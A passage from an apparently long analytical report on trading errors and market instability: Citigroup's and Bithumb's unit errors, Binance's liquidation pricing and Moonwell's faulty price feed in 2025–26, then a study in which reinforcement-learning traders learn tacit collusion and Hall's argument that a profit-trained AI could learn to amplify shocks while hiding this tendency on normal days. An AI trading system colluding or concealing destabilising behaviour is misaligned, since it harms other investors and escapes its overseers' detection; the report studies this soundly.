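The firm also had teams to watch orders as they traded. The team responsible for the firm's own desks was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that mainly watched clients' orders. This desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million but did not pass them on. As the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause, but did not at first connect the fall to Citigroup. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the incident at 09:31,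 some 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

At 09:07 the trader checked the desk's overall risk, expecting the client's trade to have left the desk with about $1.1 billion of long exposure. Instead the screen showed a short position of $800 million, mainly in European shares, and it was growing fast. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and cancelled the order after several attempts.

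### Limits on parts but not on the whole

Citigroup's $2 billion limit applied to each stock separately, so it could have let through a 349-stock basket worth almost $700 billion. It blocked more than half of the mistaken $444 billion basket only because some stocks have a much larger weight in the index than others. If the $444 billion had been spread evenly, each order would have been worth about $1.3 billion and none would have reached the limit. Knight had a similar gap: it capped positions for some trading groups but had no firm-wide limit that could automatically block orders.

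Both British regulators considered a hard block on the total value of a basket to be the main missing safeguard. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and its limit was $4 billion by the time of the error. The London desk adopted the same limit 11 days after the incident. That limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken order for $3.9 billion would still pass. A much lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also interrupt genuine large trades.

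Limiting an order's size relative to normal trading deals with part of this problem. Citigroup already blocked orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume if they went straight to an exchange, but not if they first passed through its algorithms. According to the FCA, the same limit would have blocked every order in the basket. The gap matters because once an algorithm splits an order into small pieces, each piece looks harmless on its own.

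Citigroup had also suffered a software failure much like Knight's. In January 2021 its staff switched off some checks in the router that sent orders to exchanges, because another system already performed them. A bug caused the change to also disable a control against duplicate orders. In May one client order produced 1,066,493 child orders, at about 600 a second, before an IT team cancelled it. The people monitoring the algorithm received no warning, because the disabled control also generated the warnings.

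The PRA found that Citigroup tested its systems separately but did not test the path of an order through all of them. Such tests can miss faults in the connections between systems. Knight's order handling system had the information that could have stopped its router, and Citigroup switched off checks because it assumed another system made them unnecessary.

### Why Citigroup's order moved indices and Knight's did not

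Knight built up positions of $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $150 million a minute. Citigroup sold about $100 million a minute for 15 minutes. Yet within five minutes of Citigroup's first sales, the MSCI index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close.

The direction of the trades probably explains much of the difference. Knight's faulty servers bought some stocks and sold others, presumably depending on what each customer had ordered. The firm's purchases and short sales nearly balanced, leaving a net purchase of only $350 million. An index averages many shares, so rises in some offset falls in others. Citigroup's orders were all sales, in nearly 300 stocks from the same index. The British holiday may also have left fewer buyers than usual.

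Knight's trades distorted the prices of individual shares. In 75 stocks, they made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones, but Knight bore most of the cost. It was left with shares it had bought at prices its own buying had raised, and with short positions it had opened at prices its own selling had lowered. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of these positions.

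Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3% of what it sold. That figure excludes the losses of any investors who sold European shares during the same few minutes. Regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million, more than its trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was under 3% of its loss. The FCA based its fine on the desks' revenue since May 2013, when the New York desk had received the limit that London lacked.

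It is less certain how much of the index's fall Citigroup caused. The FCA says only that the incident "coincided with" the drop, and measuring the fall from the previous close includes any decline before the order began. At its average pace, Citigroup would have sold about $500 million across 13 countries in the first five minutes. That seems small for a fall of this size, so other traders' reactions may have amplified it, as they did in 2010, though the FCA's notice does not cover their orders.

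Neither error led to wider financial instability, and the sharp drop in indices after Citigroup's order lasted only a few minutes. Knight's error came closer to showing how such instability could arise. The loss caused Knight serious problems in meeting capital requirements, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading company. Knight was involved in a tenth of American share trading, so its sudden failure could have harmed customers and firms that had nothing to do with the faulty code.

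### Bithumb: bitcoins instead of won

On the evening of 6 February 2026, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, Bithumb, made a larger error of units and accidentally paid out bitcoins to customers. The country's regulator, the Financial Services Commission, confirmed the payout in *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026). The exchange had meant to hand out 620,000 won, about $420, in a promotion. An employee mistakenly entered 620,000 bitcoins instead, worth about $41 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026). The newspaper reports 249 recipients, while Reuters' *South Korean crypto firm accidentally sends $44 billion in bitcoins to users* (2026) mentions 695 affected customers.

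*Bithumb's Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges* (Jin, 2026) reports that Bithumb owned 175 bitcoins and held 42,619 for users at the end of September 2025. It could credit customers with more than 14 times that total because it records trades in an internal ledger, without writing each one to the public blockchain, and its system did not check payouts against actual holdings. Some recipients sold immediately, and bitcoin's price on the exchange dropped. Bithumb noticed the error after about 20 minutes and suspended trading and withdrawals 15 minutes later.

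Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the bitcoins before anyone had traded them, and most of the rest later. In April the exchange was still trying to recover about 700 million won and had asked for the provisional seizure of some users' accounts, according to Financial News' *Of 62 Trillion Won, 700 Million Is Still Unrecovered* (2026). By June it had paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026).

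Both unit errors multiplied the intended amount by the price of one unit, which was $7,684 at Citigroup and about 98 million won at Bithumb. Even a generous size limit can catch mistakes this large, but it would be much less useful if someone confused units of similar value, such as dollars and euros.

Bithumb, like Knight, made a deployment error. Financial News (2026) reports that the exchange's chief executive told parliament that, during a system upgrade, it had omitted an existing requirement for several approvals. He also admitted that it had not set up a separate account for promotional payouts. An account holding only the money for the promotion would have capped the loss even without the approvals.

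Bithumb's error had a precedent in 2018, when an employee of Samsung Securities, a Korean broker, entered shares instead of cash when paying a dividend to staff. The firm created more shares than it was authorised to issue, and its share price fell sharply when some were sold. Bithumb's rival Upbit already had a safeguard against such errors. Since 2017 it has allowed payouts only of assets it holds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. In April 2026, after inspections prompted by Bithumb's error, the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) called for exchanges to compare balances in real time. This can reveal nonexistent coins soon after they enter a ledger, whereas a block like Upbit's prevents them from entering it.

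## The October 2025 crypto liquidations: automatic rules and wrong prices

On 10 October 2025, four months before Bithumb's mistaken payout, crypto prices fell sharply and exchanges' software automatically closed about $19 billion of customers' positions. This was the largest single-day total on record, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). On Binance, the largest exchange, the software also valued some customers' collateral far below its price in other markets, and closed some positions as a result. Times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

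### How an exchange closes a losing position

Much crypto trading takes place in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader posts collateral and takes a position many times larger. Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu (2026) found in *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* that some large platforms let even small investors take positions of up to 150 times their own money.

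The exchange sets a maintenance margin, the smallest stake a trader must keep as a share of the position. Suppose a trader holds $100,000 of bitcoin futures with $10,000 of collateral, and the maintenance margin is 5%. If bitcoin falls by a fraction x, the trader loses $100,000x, and forced liquidation begins when

10,000 − 100,000x = 0.05 × 100,000(1 − x)

x = 5,000 / 95,000 ≈ 5.3%

The software then sells the position. The trader still has about $4,700 at that point, and this money protects the exchange if the sale fetches a worse price than expected. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues note that platforms usually don't promise to warn customers and expect them to watch their own margin.

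The calculation needs a second price if the collateral is itself a crypto token. Say the trader posted 10,000 tokens that are meant to be worth a dollar each, and the exchange's price feed shows 65 cents. The collateral now counts as $6,500, so liquidation begins when

6,500 − 100,000x = 0.05 × 100,000(1 − x)

x = 1,500 / 95,000 ≈ 1.6%

A trader who had posted fewer than about 7,700 tokens would face liquidation even if bitcoin's price had not fallen. The error also does more harm when the market is already falling. If bitcoin is down 4%, the original trader is safe with the token priced at a dollar but faces liquidation if it is priced below 88 cents.

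### Choosing a price feed

The builder of a price feed, which crypto developers call an oracle, must decide which markets it draws on and how often it updates. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) describes the feeds behind Aave, a program that makes loans against crypto collateral. Its feed for ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, updated when the price had moved by 0.5% or an hour had passed. On 10 October it updated 122 times. At most 24 of these updates came from the hourly rule, so price moves triggered about 100. The feed was involved in 258 liquidations that day, which shows that frequent updates don't prevent liquidations when the market is falling.

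According to Hauzen's *Binance's Role In The 10 October 2025 Crypto Crash* (2026), an account by a Hong Kong law firm, Binance valued collateral using prices from its own platform. This is arguably reasonable, because an exchange that has to sell a customer's collateral will often sell it in its own market. But the local price is a good guide to a token's value only while traders can move tokens and money between markets.

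### What happened on 10 October

Donald Trump announced a further 100% tariff on China at 20:50, when American stock markets were closed for the weekend, according to White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. The data company Amberdata treats an earlier tariff announcement, at 14:57, as the main news and asks why the market took more than five hours to collapse. It attributes the collapse to a crash in the value of collateral at 20:50. The 20:50 tariff announcement seems a simpler explanation.

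Bitcoin fell about 15% within hours, from about $122,000 to $104,000. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* puts the market's low at 21:20 to 21:21. The severe fall in three collateral tokens came after 21:36. One of them, USDe, which is designed to stay at a dollar, dropped below 66 cents on Binance, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). The other two, WBETH and BNSOL, represent holdings of the coins ether and SOL that earn rewards. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* gives a low of $430.65 for WBETH, about an eighth of ether's low that day. BNSOL fell to $34.90, about a fifth of SOL's low.

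USDe stayed close to a dollar in trading pools outside Binance, and its issuer, Ethena, continued to redeem it, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*. Traders should have been able to profit by buying USDe on Binance and selling it elsewhere, which would have raised its price on Binance. But they first had to move their tokens, and Binance's transfer system was slow from 21:18 to 21:51, according to a summary of the exchange's later report carried by MEXC, another exchange. This may explain the first 15 minutes of the price gap. During the remaining 25 minutes or so, congestion on the Ethereum blockchain could still have slowed transfers.

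According to AMBCrypto, Binance later accepted that the abnormal prices had contributed to some liquidations. Binance says its order-matching systems worked throughout. If so, the liquidation software worked as specified, comparing each customer's collateral with the required margin and closing positions that fell short. People did trade the token at 65 cents on Binance, but it was worth about a dollar elsewhere. This was a specification error, because the rule used the price in one disrupted market as the token's value.

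Binance already knew of part of the problem and had announced, days before the crash, that it would value WBETH and BNSOL by the coins they represent. Hauzen dates the announcement to 6 October and the change to 14 October. Hauzen also repeats reports that attackers exploited the delay by selling about $90 million of USDe, but nobody has proved this. Finextra argues that only an independent audit could establish how Binance's mechanisms operated that night.

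Some other extreme prices were unrelated to collateral. ATOM, a token worth about $3.50 two days later, reportedly traded below one cent on Binance. Binance said customers had left limit orders to buy open for years, some since 2019, and that sell orders were filled against them when no other buyers remained. Trades against one-cent "stub quotes" in May 2010 happened in the same way.

### Compensation and a changed rule

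By 12 October Binance had paid about $283 million, mostly to customers who had used the three tokens as collateral and lost money between 21:36 and 22:16. According to The Block, it based the payments on the difference between each customer's liquidation price and the market price at midnight. Two days later it promised another $300 million to customers whose positions it had liquidated and $100 million in cheap loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). By January the $283 million had grown to $328 million, which is consistent with Bloomberg's figure of around $600 million in total compensation.

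Binance also added redemption prices to its indices for the tokens and set a minimum price in the USDe index. *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*, by the crypto investment firm Galaxy, argues that valuing a token by what it represents protects customers from a brief panic but fails if something is really wrong with the issuer.

Binance reduced the risk of liquidating sound customers too early by accepting a greater risk of liquidating others too late. In the earlier example, if the token were really worth 65 cents but the index still showed a dollar, liquidation would begin only after bitcoin had fallen 5.3%. By then the trader's real stake would be down to about $1,240, and a further fall of just over 1% would wipe it out and leave the exchange with a loss.

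### When the losers cannot pay

Liquidation can fail to cover a trader's losses even when prices are accurate. Suppose bitcoin drops 12% before the exchange can sell the $100,000 position. The trader has lost $12,000 but posted only $10,000 in collateral. A trader on the other side of the contract, who bet on a fall, has made $12,000, and the exchange is $2,000 short.

Most exchanges first draw on an insurance fund. If that runs out, they turn to automatic deleveraging, in which software closes winning positions early to cover the shortfall. In this example, it could close the winner's position at the price where the loser's collateral ran out, so the winner would receive $10,000 instead of $12,000. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) traces the usual way of choosing which winning positions to close to the exchange BitMEX, which began ranking them by profit multiplied by leverage in 2016. Exchanges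 that handle well over 95% of perpetual futures trading, including Binance and Hyperliquid, use this ranking.

The ranking can give the wrong result for a trader who has other holdings outside the exchange. Someone who owns bitcoin may bet on a fall to protect its value, so that when the price drops, the profit on the bet offsets the loss on the coins. If the exchange closes the bet, this cautious trader is fully exposed to any further fall. Chitra notes that highly profitable traders with low leverage complained about deleveraging in several past episodes.

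On 10 October Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions through auto-deleveraging in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the day's total at $2.05 billion and the main episode between 21:16 and 21:21, before the severe fall in USDe on Binance. Chitra compared Hyperliquid's closures with other ways of sharing the same shortfall. He estimated that winners lost between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit than necessary, and that about $654 million of the closures, nearly a third of the total, were excessive. Hyperliquid's software had followed its published ranking, so the ranking rule caused the excess.

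Chitra also proves that no rule of this kind can fully satisfy three aims at once: keeping the exchange solvent, preserving its revenue and treating traders fairly. He works for Gauntlet, a company that models risk for crypto projects, so he has some professional interest in better rules, but his calculation uses public data. He suspects Binance overused deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid did. This is harder to check because, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains, researchers can reconstruct Hyperliquid's decisions in detail but not Binance's.

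### How much damage the wrong prices did

Binance blamed the crash on the tariff news, heavy borrowing and a lack of buyers. In the January report summarised by CryptoNewz (2026), it said about 75% of the liquidations took place before its index prices went wrong. If that is correct, the wrong prices directly caused at most about a quarter of the total. Binance had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its statement that the "severe" fall began after 21:36 does not rule out smaller errors before then. A collateral price of 88 cents was enough to liquidate the trader in the example when the market had already fallen 4%.

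Independent figures also suggest that leverage mattered more. The value of outstanding crypto futures reached a record $220 billion on 6 October, according to a Galaxy report on crypto borrowing. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that by the same date the annual cost of holding a leveraged bet on rising prices had climbed from about 10% to nearly 30%, which means many traders were already paying heavily to bet on a rise. A 15% fall in bitcoin is almost three times the fall that liquidated the trader in the example. Anyone who opened a position near the top with that much leverage would have lost it whatever USDe was worth.

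The wrong prices were more dangerous for cautious traders. A trader with 25,000 tokens behind the same $100,000 position could survive a 15% fall if each token counted as a dollar. If each token counted as 65 cents, the trader's remaining stake after that fall would be $1,250, well below the required $4,250.

Galaxy's breakdown by exchange supports this. Hyperliquid reported $10.1 billion of the more than $17 billion in futures liquidations, Bybit $4.6 billion and Binance only $2.3 billion. But Proof of Talk, a crypto conference organiser, reports that Garcia Ocampo and colleagues found total liquidations were at least $19 billion, because exchanges limit how many they report each second. Hyperliquid's records are complete, however, so Galaxy's comparison may understate Binance's share.

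Another question is how far liquidations caused further liquidations. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used the complete trading record of one public venue to estimate the branching ratio, the amount of further liquidation that each dollar of liquidation directly triggers. Two of the three methods gave about 0.1 to 0.2. At a ratio of r, a first dollar leads to a total of

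1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

or $1.11 to $1.25 here. A cascade sustains itself only when r reaches 1, much as the 2010 sell order could accelerate without limit only above a certain feedback. So amplification on that venue was modest, and most of its liquidations came from price falls that its own earlier liquidations had not caused. Some of those falls may have come from liquidations on other exchanges, in which case the ratio for the whole market was higher.

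Garcia Ocampo and colleagues found, according to Proof of Talk, that an outage at Binance also prevented some investors from closing their positions. The timing of the USDe fall does not reflect this harm. Overall, the evidence supports Binance's claim that leverage and thin markets explain most of the liquidations, but the wrong prices added avoidable losses.

The losses stayed largely within crypto, so the crash was a case of market instability rather than wider financial instability. The market value of all cryptoassets fell by more than $500 billion, according to Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025), and partly recovered over the weekend. The $19 billion is the total size of the positions closed, so traders' own losses were smaller. Large banks had little direct exposure to cryptoassets. In its December quarterly review, the BIS (2025), the central banks'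 own bank, described prices of risky assets as still historically high. Proof of Talk found no evidence of contagion to the wider financial system.

### Moonwell's one-dollar ether

A smaller case in February 2026 involved a price that was wrong in every market. Moonwell, a lending program on several blockchains, accepts tokens including cbETH as collateral. Coinbase, an exchange, issues cbETH as a claim on ether. At 18:01 on 15 February, a change to Moonwell's price feeds took effect, and the program began to value cbETH at about a dollar instead of $2,200 (Bondarev 2026, *Oracle Bug Wipes $1.78M From Moonwell Lending Platform*).

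The exact figure was $1.12, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. One cbETH is worth slightly more than one ether, so the program may have read a price in ether as a price in dollars. That would be a unit error, like those at Citigroup and Bithumb. Unlike the rule at Binance, it was an operational error, since nobody intended to value cbETH this way. It would also have been easier to catch, because a check for sudden changes would almost certainly have flagged a fall of 99.95%, whereas people were trading USDe at 65 cents.

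Moonwell's program lets outsiders repay part of a borrower's debt in return for collateral. Outsiders took 1,096 cbETH, worth $2.44 million, which the program valued at about $1,230 in total. The borrowers lost their collateral while most of their debts remained unpaid. Other users posted a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million of loans it could not recover.

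A Moonwell contributor had submitted the faulty code with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, listed as co-author. The listing doesn't show whether the contributor or the model made the mistake. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, a security auditor who first blamed the model later said that experienced programmers could have made the same error. Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million to another wrong price in November 2025.

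Moonwell's risk managers responded within minutes by lowering the limits on new deposits and loans. Correcting the price took longer because the platform's rules required a vote and a five-day wait before any such change, CryptoNewz reports. The wait gives users time to object to a bad change, but here it also delayed fixing a bad change that had already passed.

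## Trading algorithms that learn to collude when told to maximise profit

Trading systems trained by reinforcement learning find their own rules, unlike Binance's liquidation software and the 2010 sell algorithm, which followed rules that people had written. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several such systems are each rewarded for their own trading profit. The systems learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they could not communicate. This raised profits for all of them at other investors' expense.

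Collusion between trading algorithms is an unusual specification error because the algorithms' owners would have no reason to complain. Each owner asked for profit and got more than competition would allow. The instruction to maximise profit left out the public's interest in fair prices and liquid markets.

The latest version of the study is a July 2025 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not peer-review its working papers. Dou and colleagues list it as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

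### The simulated market

In each period the simulated market trades a new asset, comparable to an option about to expire, which pays out its true value at the end of the period. Two informed traders know this value in advance. They represent hedge funds with good forecasts, and in the experiments learning systems play their role. A noise trader buys or sells random amounts. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below the asset's long-run average value. A market maker sees the combined order of the informed and noise traders, but not their individual orders, and sets a price. It tries to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from the true value.

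An informed trader who knows that the asset is cheap wants to buy, but its own purchases raise the price that it and its rival pay. The study's baseline settings imply that each unit bought raises the price by about 0.002. If the asset is worth 1 more than average, the possible results, leaving out the noise trader, include these:

| Orders | Rise in price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
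|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 167 units | 0.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Both buy 125 units | 0.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| First buys 167, second buys 125 | 0.58 | 69.4 | 52.1 |

In a single period, 167 units is the better choice whatever the other trader does, so two competitors both buy 167. In a cartel, where traders act together as one monopolist, each would buy 125. Both would then earn more, but each would have an incentive to buy extra while the other kept to 125.

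### How a Q-learning trader learns

The informed traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the current and future profit from each possible order in each situation. A situation is defined by the previous period's price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. With 3,100 possible situations and 15 possible orders, the table has 46,500 entries. The trader never sees its rival's orders and does not know how the market sets prices.

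After each period, the trader updates the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here s is the situation, x the order, π the profit just earned and s′ the next situation. The last term is the highest estimate for any order x′ in that next situation. The weight on new experience, α, is 0.01 in the baseline, and ρ, which discounts future profit, is 0.95. Suppose the current estimate is 1,000, the trader earns 60, and the highest estimate for the next situation is 1,010. The new estimate is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (60 + 0.95 × 1,010), or about 1,000.2, so each experience changes the estimate only slightly.

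At first the trader picks nearly all its orders at random (exploration). It gradually makes fewer random choices and more often picks the order with the highest estimate (exploitation). Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and continued each run until no trader's strategy had changed for a million periods.

### Measuring collusion

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run by breaking ranks at the others' expense. The study places profits on a scale between the two benchmarks:

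Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example above, traders who each earned 60 would score (60 − 55.6) / (62.5 − 55.6), or about 0.64. The simulated traders earned more than the competitive profit across a wide range of settings. In his 2024 speech, Hall summarised an earlier version of the study and said that in some environments their profits were "almost equivalent to full cartel performance".

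With two traders, even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors do, so a high score can mean a modest gain in profit. The traders also chose from a narrow menu, which in the example ran from about 121 to 171 units, just beyond the benchmark at each end. Two traders who always picked from this menu at random would score about 0.68 without having learned anything. A high score therefore shows that the traders failed to reach the competitive outcome, but not why. Finding the reason requires looking at how they behaved, and Dou and colleagues found two different explanations.

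### Low noise: a price move that ends the cooperation

Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that firms can collude without talking if they can detect cheating from prices. Each firm holds back as long as the price looks normal. After a suspicious price, all of them compete hard for a while, and the prospect of losing the extra profit from collusion deters cheating. In the example, a trader who buys 167 instead of 125 gains 6.9 at once and loses 6.9 in each later period of competition. If every period offered the same opportunity, two periods of competition would be enough to make cheating unprofitable.

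This only works if cheating is visible. Buying 167 instead of 125 raises the price by an extra 0.08. In the low-noise experiments, random trading typically moved the price by only 0.0002, so the previous price showed clearly whether an algorithm had traded aggressively.

The learning traders ended up behaving much as this theory predicts, although they do not reason about rivals. During early exploration, aggressive orders earned well because rivals were ordering at random. When random choices became rarer, all the traders ordered aggressively at once, and their estimates for those orders sank towards the competitive level. Through occasional random trials, they then learned that cautious orders earned more when the last price had moved only moderately given the asset's value. Cautious orders kept price moves moderate, so these conditions recurred. After a large price move, aggressive orders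 were still the best choice, and the traders returned to them. Each trader was only choosing the order with the highest estimate in its table, though to an observer the return to aggressive orders looks like punishment for cheating.

The pattern also depends on how many investors ignore news. If few do, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to avoid giving their knowledge away, and prices reveal too little for anyone to detect cheating, however low the noise.

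### High noise: caution learned from bad luck

In the high-noise experiments, random trading typically moved the price by about 0.2, more than twice the effect of one trader's cheating. The price trigger no longer worked, yet profits stayed above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to a flaw in how the algorithms learn. They call this "artificial stupidity", and call collusion through the price trigger "artificial intelligence".

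A trading algorithm tends to correct its overestimates of an order's profit but not its underestimates, because it learns only from the orders it places. Suppose it places a large buy order and the noise trader happens to buy too. The price jumps, the algorithm loses money, and it lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders. It then stops placing them, so it never discovers that it was unlucky. If the noise trader happens to sell instead, the algorithm makes an unusually large profit and raises its estimate too far. But it then places large orders often, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back down.

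This affects large orders more because noise changes their profit more. If the noise trader buys 200 units, a trader's profit falls by about 67 on an order of 167 units and by about 50 on an order of 125. The study's settings also suggest why more experience does not solve the problem. With α at 0.01, each estimate behaves roughly like an average of the last 200 tries. On an order of 167 units, noise gives that average a typical error of about 2.4. Against a competitive rival, an order of 125 earns only 3.5 less per period than an order of 167, so the trader can easily rank the two wrongly. A single trader with this bias would earn less, but when all the traders have it, they all place smaller orders and earn more.

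The two explanations make different predictions. More noise weakens collusion based on price triggers but strengthens collusion that comes from biased learning. Giving future profits more weight strengthens price-trigger collusion and has little effect on collusion from biased learning. Both kinds of collusion weaken as the number of informed traders grows.

### What other investors lose

Informed traders are useful to everyone else because their orders move prices towards the true value. If they hold back, prices carry less information. In the example, the price should rise by 1, but it rises by 0.67 under competition and by 0.5 under a cartel, so the error grows by half, from 0.33 to 0.5. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness by the variation in informed orders relative to the variation in random orders. A full cartel would lower this measure by about 44%.

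The experiments also showed lower liquidity, which the study measures by how much inventory the market maker has to take on when random orders arrive. Both effects grew with the degree of collusion, whichever of the two mechanisms had produced it. These are steady harms, and nothing in this study resembles a crash. They could still matter in a crash, since the sell order of May 2010 did its damage when liquidity was already low.

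Testing one algorithm at a time might not reveal collusion. Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, that each algorithm must be studied together with the others, because the others make up much of the environment it learns from. A firm that tested one of these algorithms alone would find that it was profitable and placed moderate orders.

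### Hall's argument about a trader that enlarges shocks

Hall called the imaginary trading network in his 2024 thought experiment "Flo". It trades by predicting what other people will buy and sell, and pays little attention to what assets are worth. His argument that it could learn to amplify shocks has five steps:

1. Prices move because of other traders' needs and limits as well as news, so predicting their orders can be profitable. Some high-frequency traders already do this over very short periods.
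2. A neural network could one day learn to do it as well as a skilled person.
3. Sudden imbalances between buyers and sellers offer such a trader its largest profits.
4. The trader's own orders can make an imbalance more likely or larger.
5. If its reward is profit alone, training will favour orders that do so.

Hall added that this tendency could stay hidden on normal days and appear only when a shock arrived.

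The first two steps are fairly safe. The third and fourth hold only in some markets, because pushing a price is usually expensive. If each unit sold lowers the price by a tenth of a cent, a trader who sells 100 units takes the price from $10.00 to $9.90 and receives $9.95 on average. Buying the units back also costs $9.95 on average, so the trader gains nothing and loses the fees. But if the fall forces the liquidation of another 100 units, the price drops to $9.80, and the trader can buy back at an average of $9.85 and make $10. Amplifying a shock is profitable when other people's rules make them sell because the price has fallen, as many did in the crypto market in October 2025.

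The last step also requires enough such episodes to learn from. Crises are rare in real data, but a simulator can generate any number of them.

A follow-up study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji comes close to testing the argument. Its simulated traders have planning modules, which estimate how today's orders will affect later opportunities. The market also contains investors who buy because prices are rising, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct prices, according to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, an abstract of the work. Goldstein reports that, without communicating, the traders bought heavily together, created bubbles and then sold together, which caused crash-like falls.

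This supports the claim that profit-seeking systems can learn to destabilise a market. It also supports the condition, since the abstract links the destabilising outcome to strong trading by investors who follow prices. But the traders in these experiments created the price swings themselves, whereas Hall was mainly concerned with a system that would amplify an outside shock.

Hall's public assessments have changed less than the technology he discusses. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. He had raised all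 three dangers in 2024. The main difference is that the 2024 trading network was hypothetical, while by late 2026 many British financial firms used agents of some kind, though rarely to trade.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period a second during American trading hours, that is about three and a half to more than 8,000 years, and no real market stays the same that long. Dou and colleagues reply that firms would train such systems in simulated markets before using them, as makers of self-driving cars do. Computing time is not an obstacle, since all 1,000 runs of an experiment took at most six hours on a cluster with 400 processor cores.

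This answers the objection about speed, but the traders in the study learned together, each adapting to the others. Competing hedge funds would train their algorithms separately, in different simulators, and it isn't clear that the resulting strategies would work together when they met. Price-trigger collusion seems most exposed to this problem, because it requires traders to react to the same prices in compatible ways. Biased learning doesn't require this, since two funds whose algorithms had each learned to be too cautious would both trade too cautiously from the first day.

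Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, which is much simpler than the deep networks Hall had in mind, so their results may not apply to those networks. They chose it because many advanced methods build on it and because they could see why it behaved as it did. Collusion persisted when they varied the learning settings and when the market maker used Q-learning too. Giving the traders more information, such as a longer history of prices, strengthened price-trigger collusion. That suggests more capable systems would not necessarily compete harder.

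The case is weaker for biased learning, which arises because a trader updates only the entry for the order it placed. A better-designed system could estimate what its other possible orders would have earned and correct the bias. A fund would also have a reason to build one, because a fund that stops being too cautious gains at its rivals' expense.

A stronger objection is that excess profits would attract new firms, whose competition would erode those profits. The study's results partly support this. In the earlier example, the competitive order with three informed traders is exactly 125 units each. If a third trader joined two that were colluding at 125, their extra profit would disappear unless all three ordered less than that. However, few firms have the forecasts and technology to become informed traders, and a newcomer that learned in the same way could end up colluding too.

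Nobody has yet confirmed a case of learned collusion in a real securities market. That is weak evidence of safety, because few such systems appear to be trading and outsiders would struggle to recognise collusion. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in mid-2026 that investors still used AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. Goldstein gives a lack of data as one reason for relying on simulations. Measuring Δ requires knowing what traders would have earned under competition, which a simulation's designer can calculate but a regulator looking at real trades would have to estimate.

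### Why laws about agreement and intent fit poorly

Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that colluding means having a secret agreement, while the study, according to its abstract, found no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about ordinary language, and Dou and colleagues concede that the biased-learning kind may not meet the definition of collusion used in earlier research on algorithms that set shop prices. But other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

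Whether to call this behaviour collusion matters more in court. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, also covers securities trading where collusion suppresses competition. Investigators usually prove a case with messages between the parties or other evidence of a shared plan. The simulated traders would leave no such evidence. Their only link is the market price, and regulators could hardly forbid traders from watching it, since every trader has to. Dou and colleagues add that the line between illegal and useful communication is especially hard to draw in finance, where sharing information can make markets more efficient and stable.

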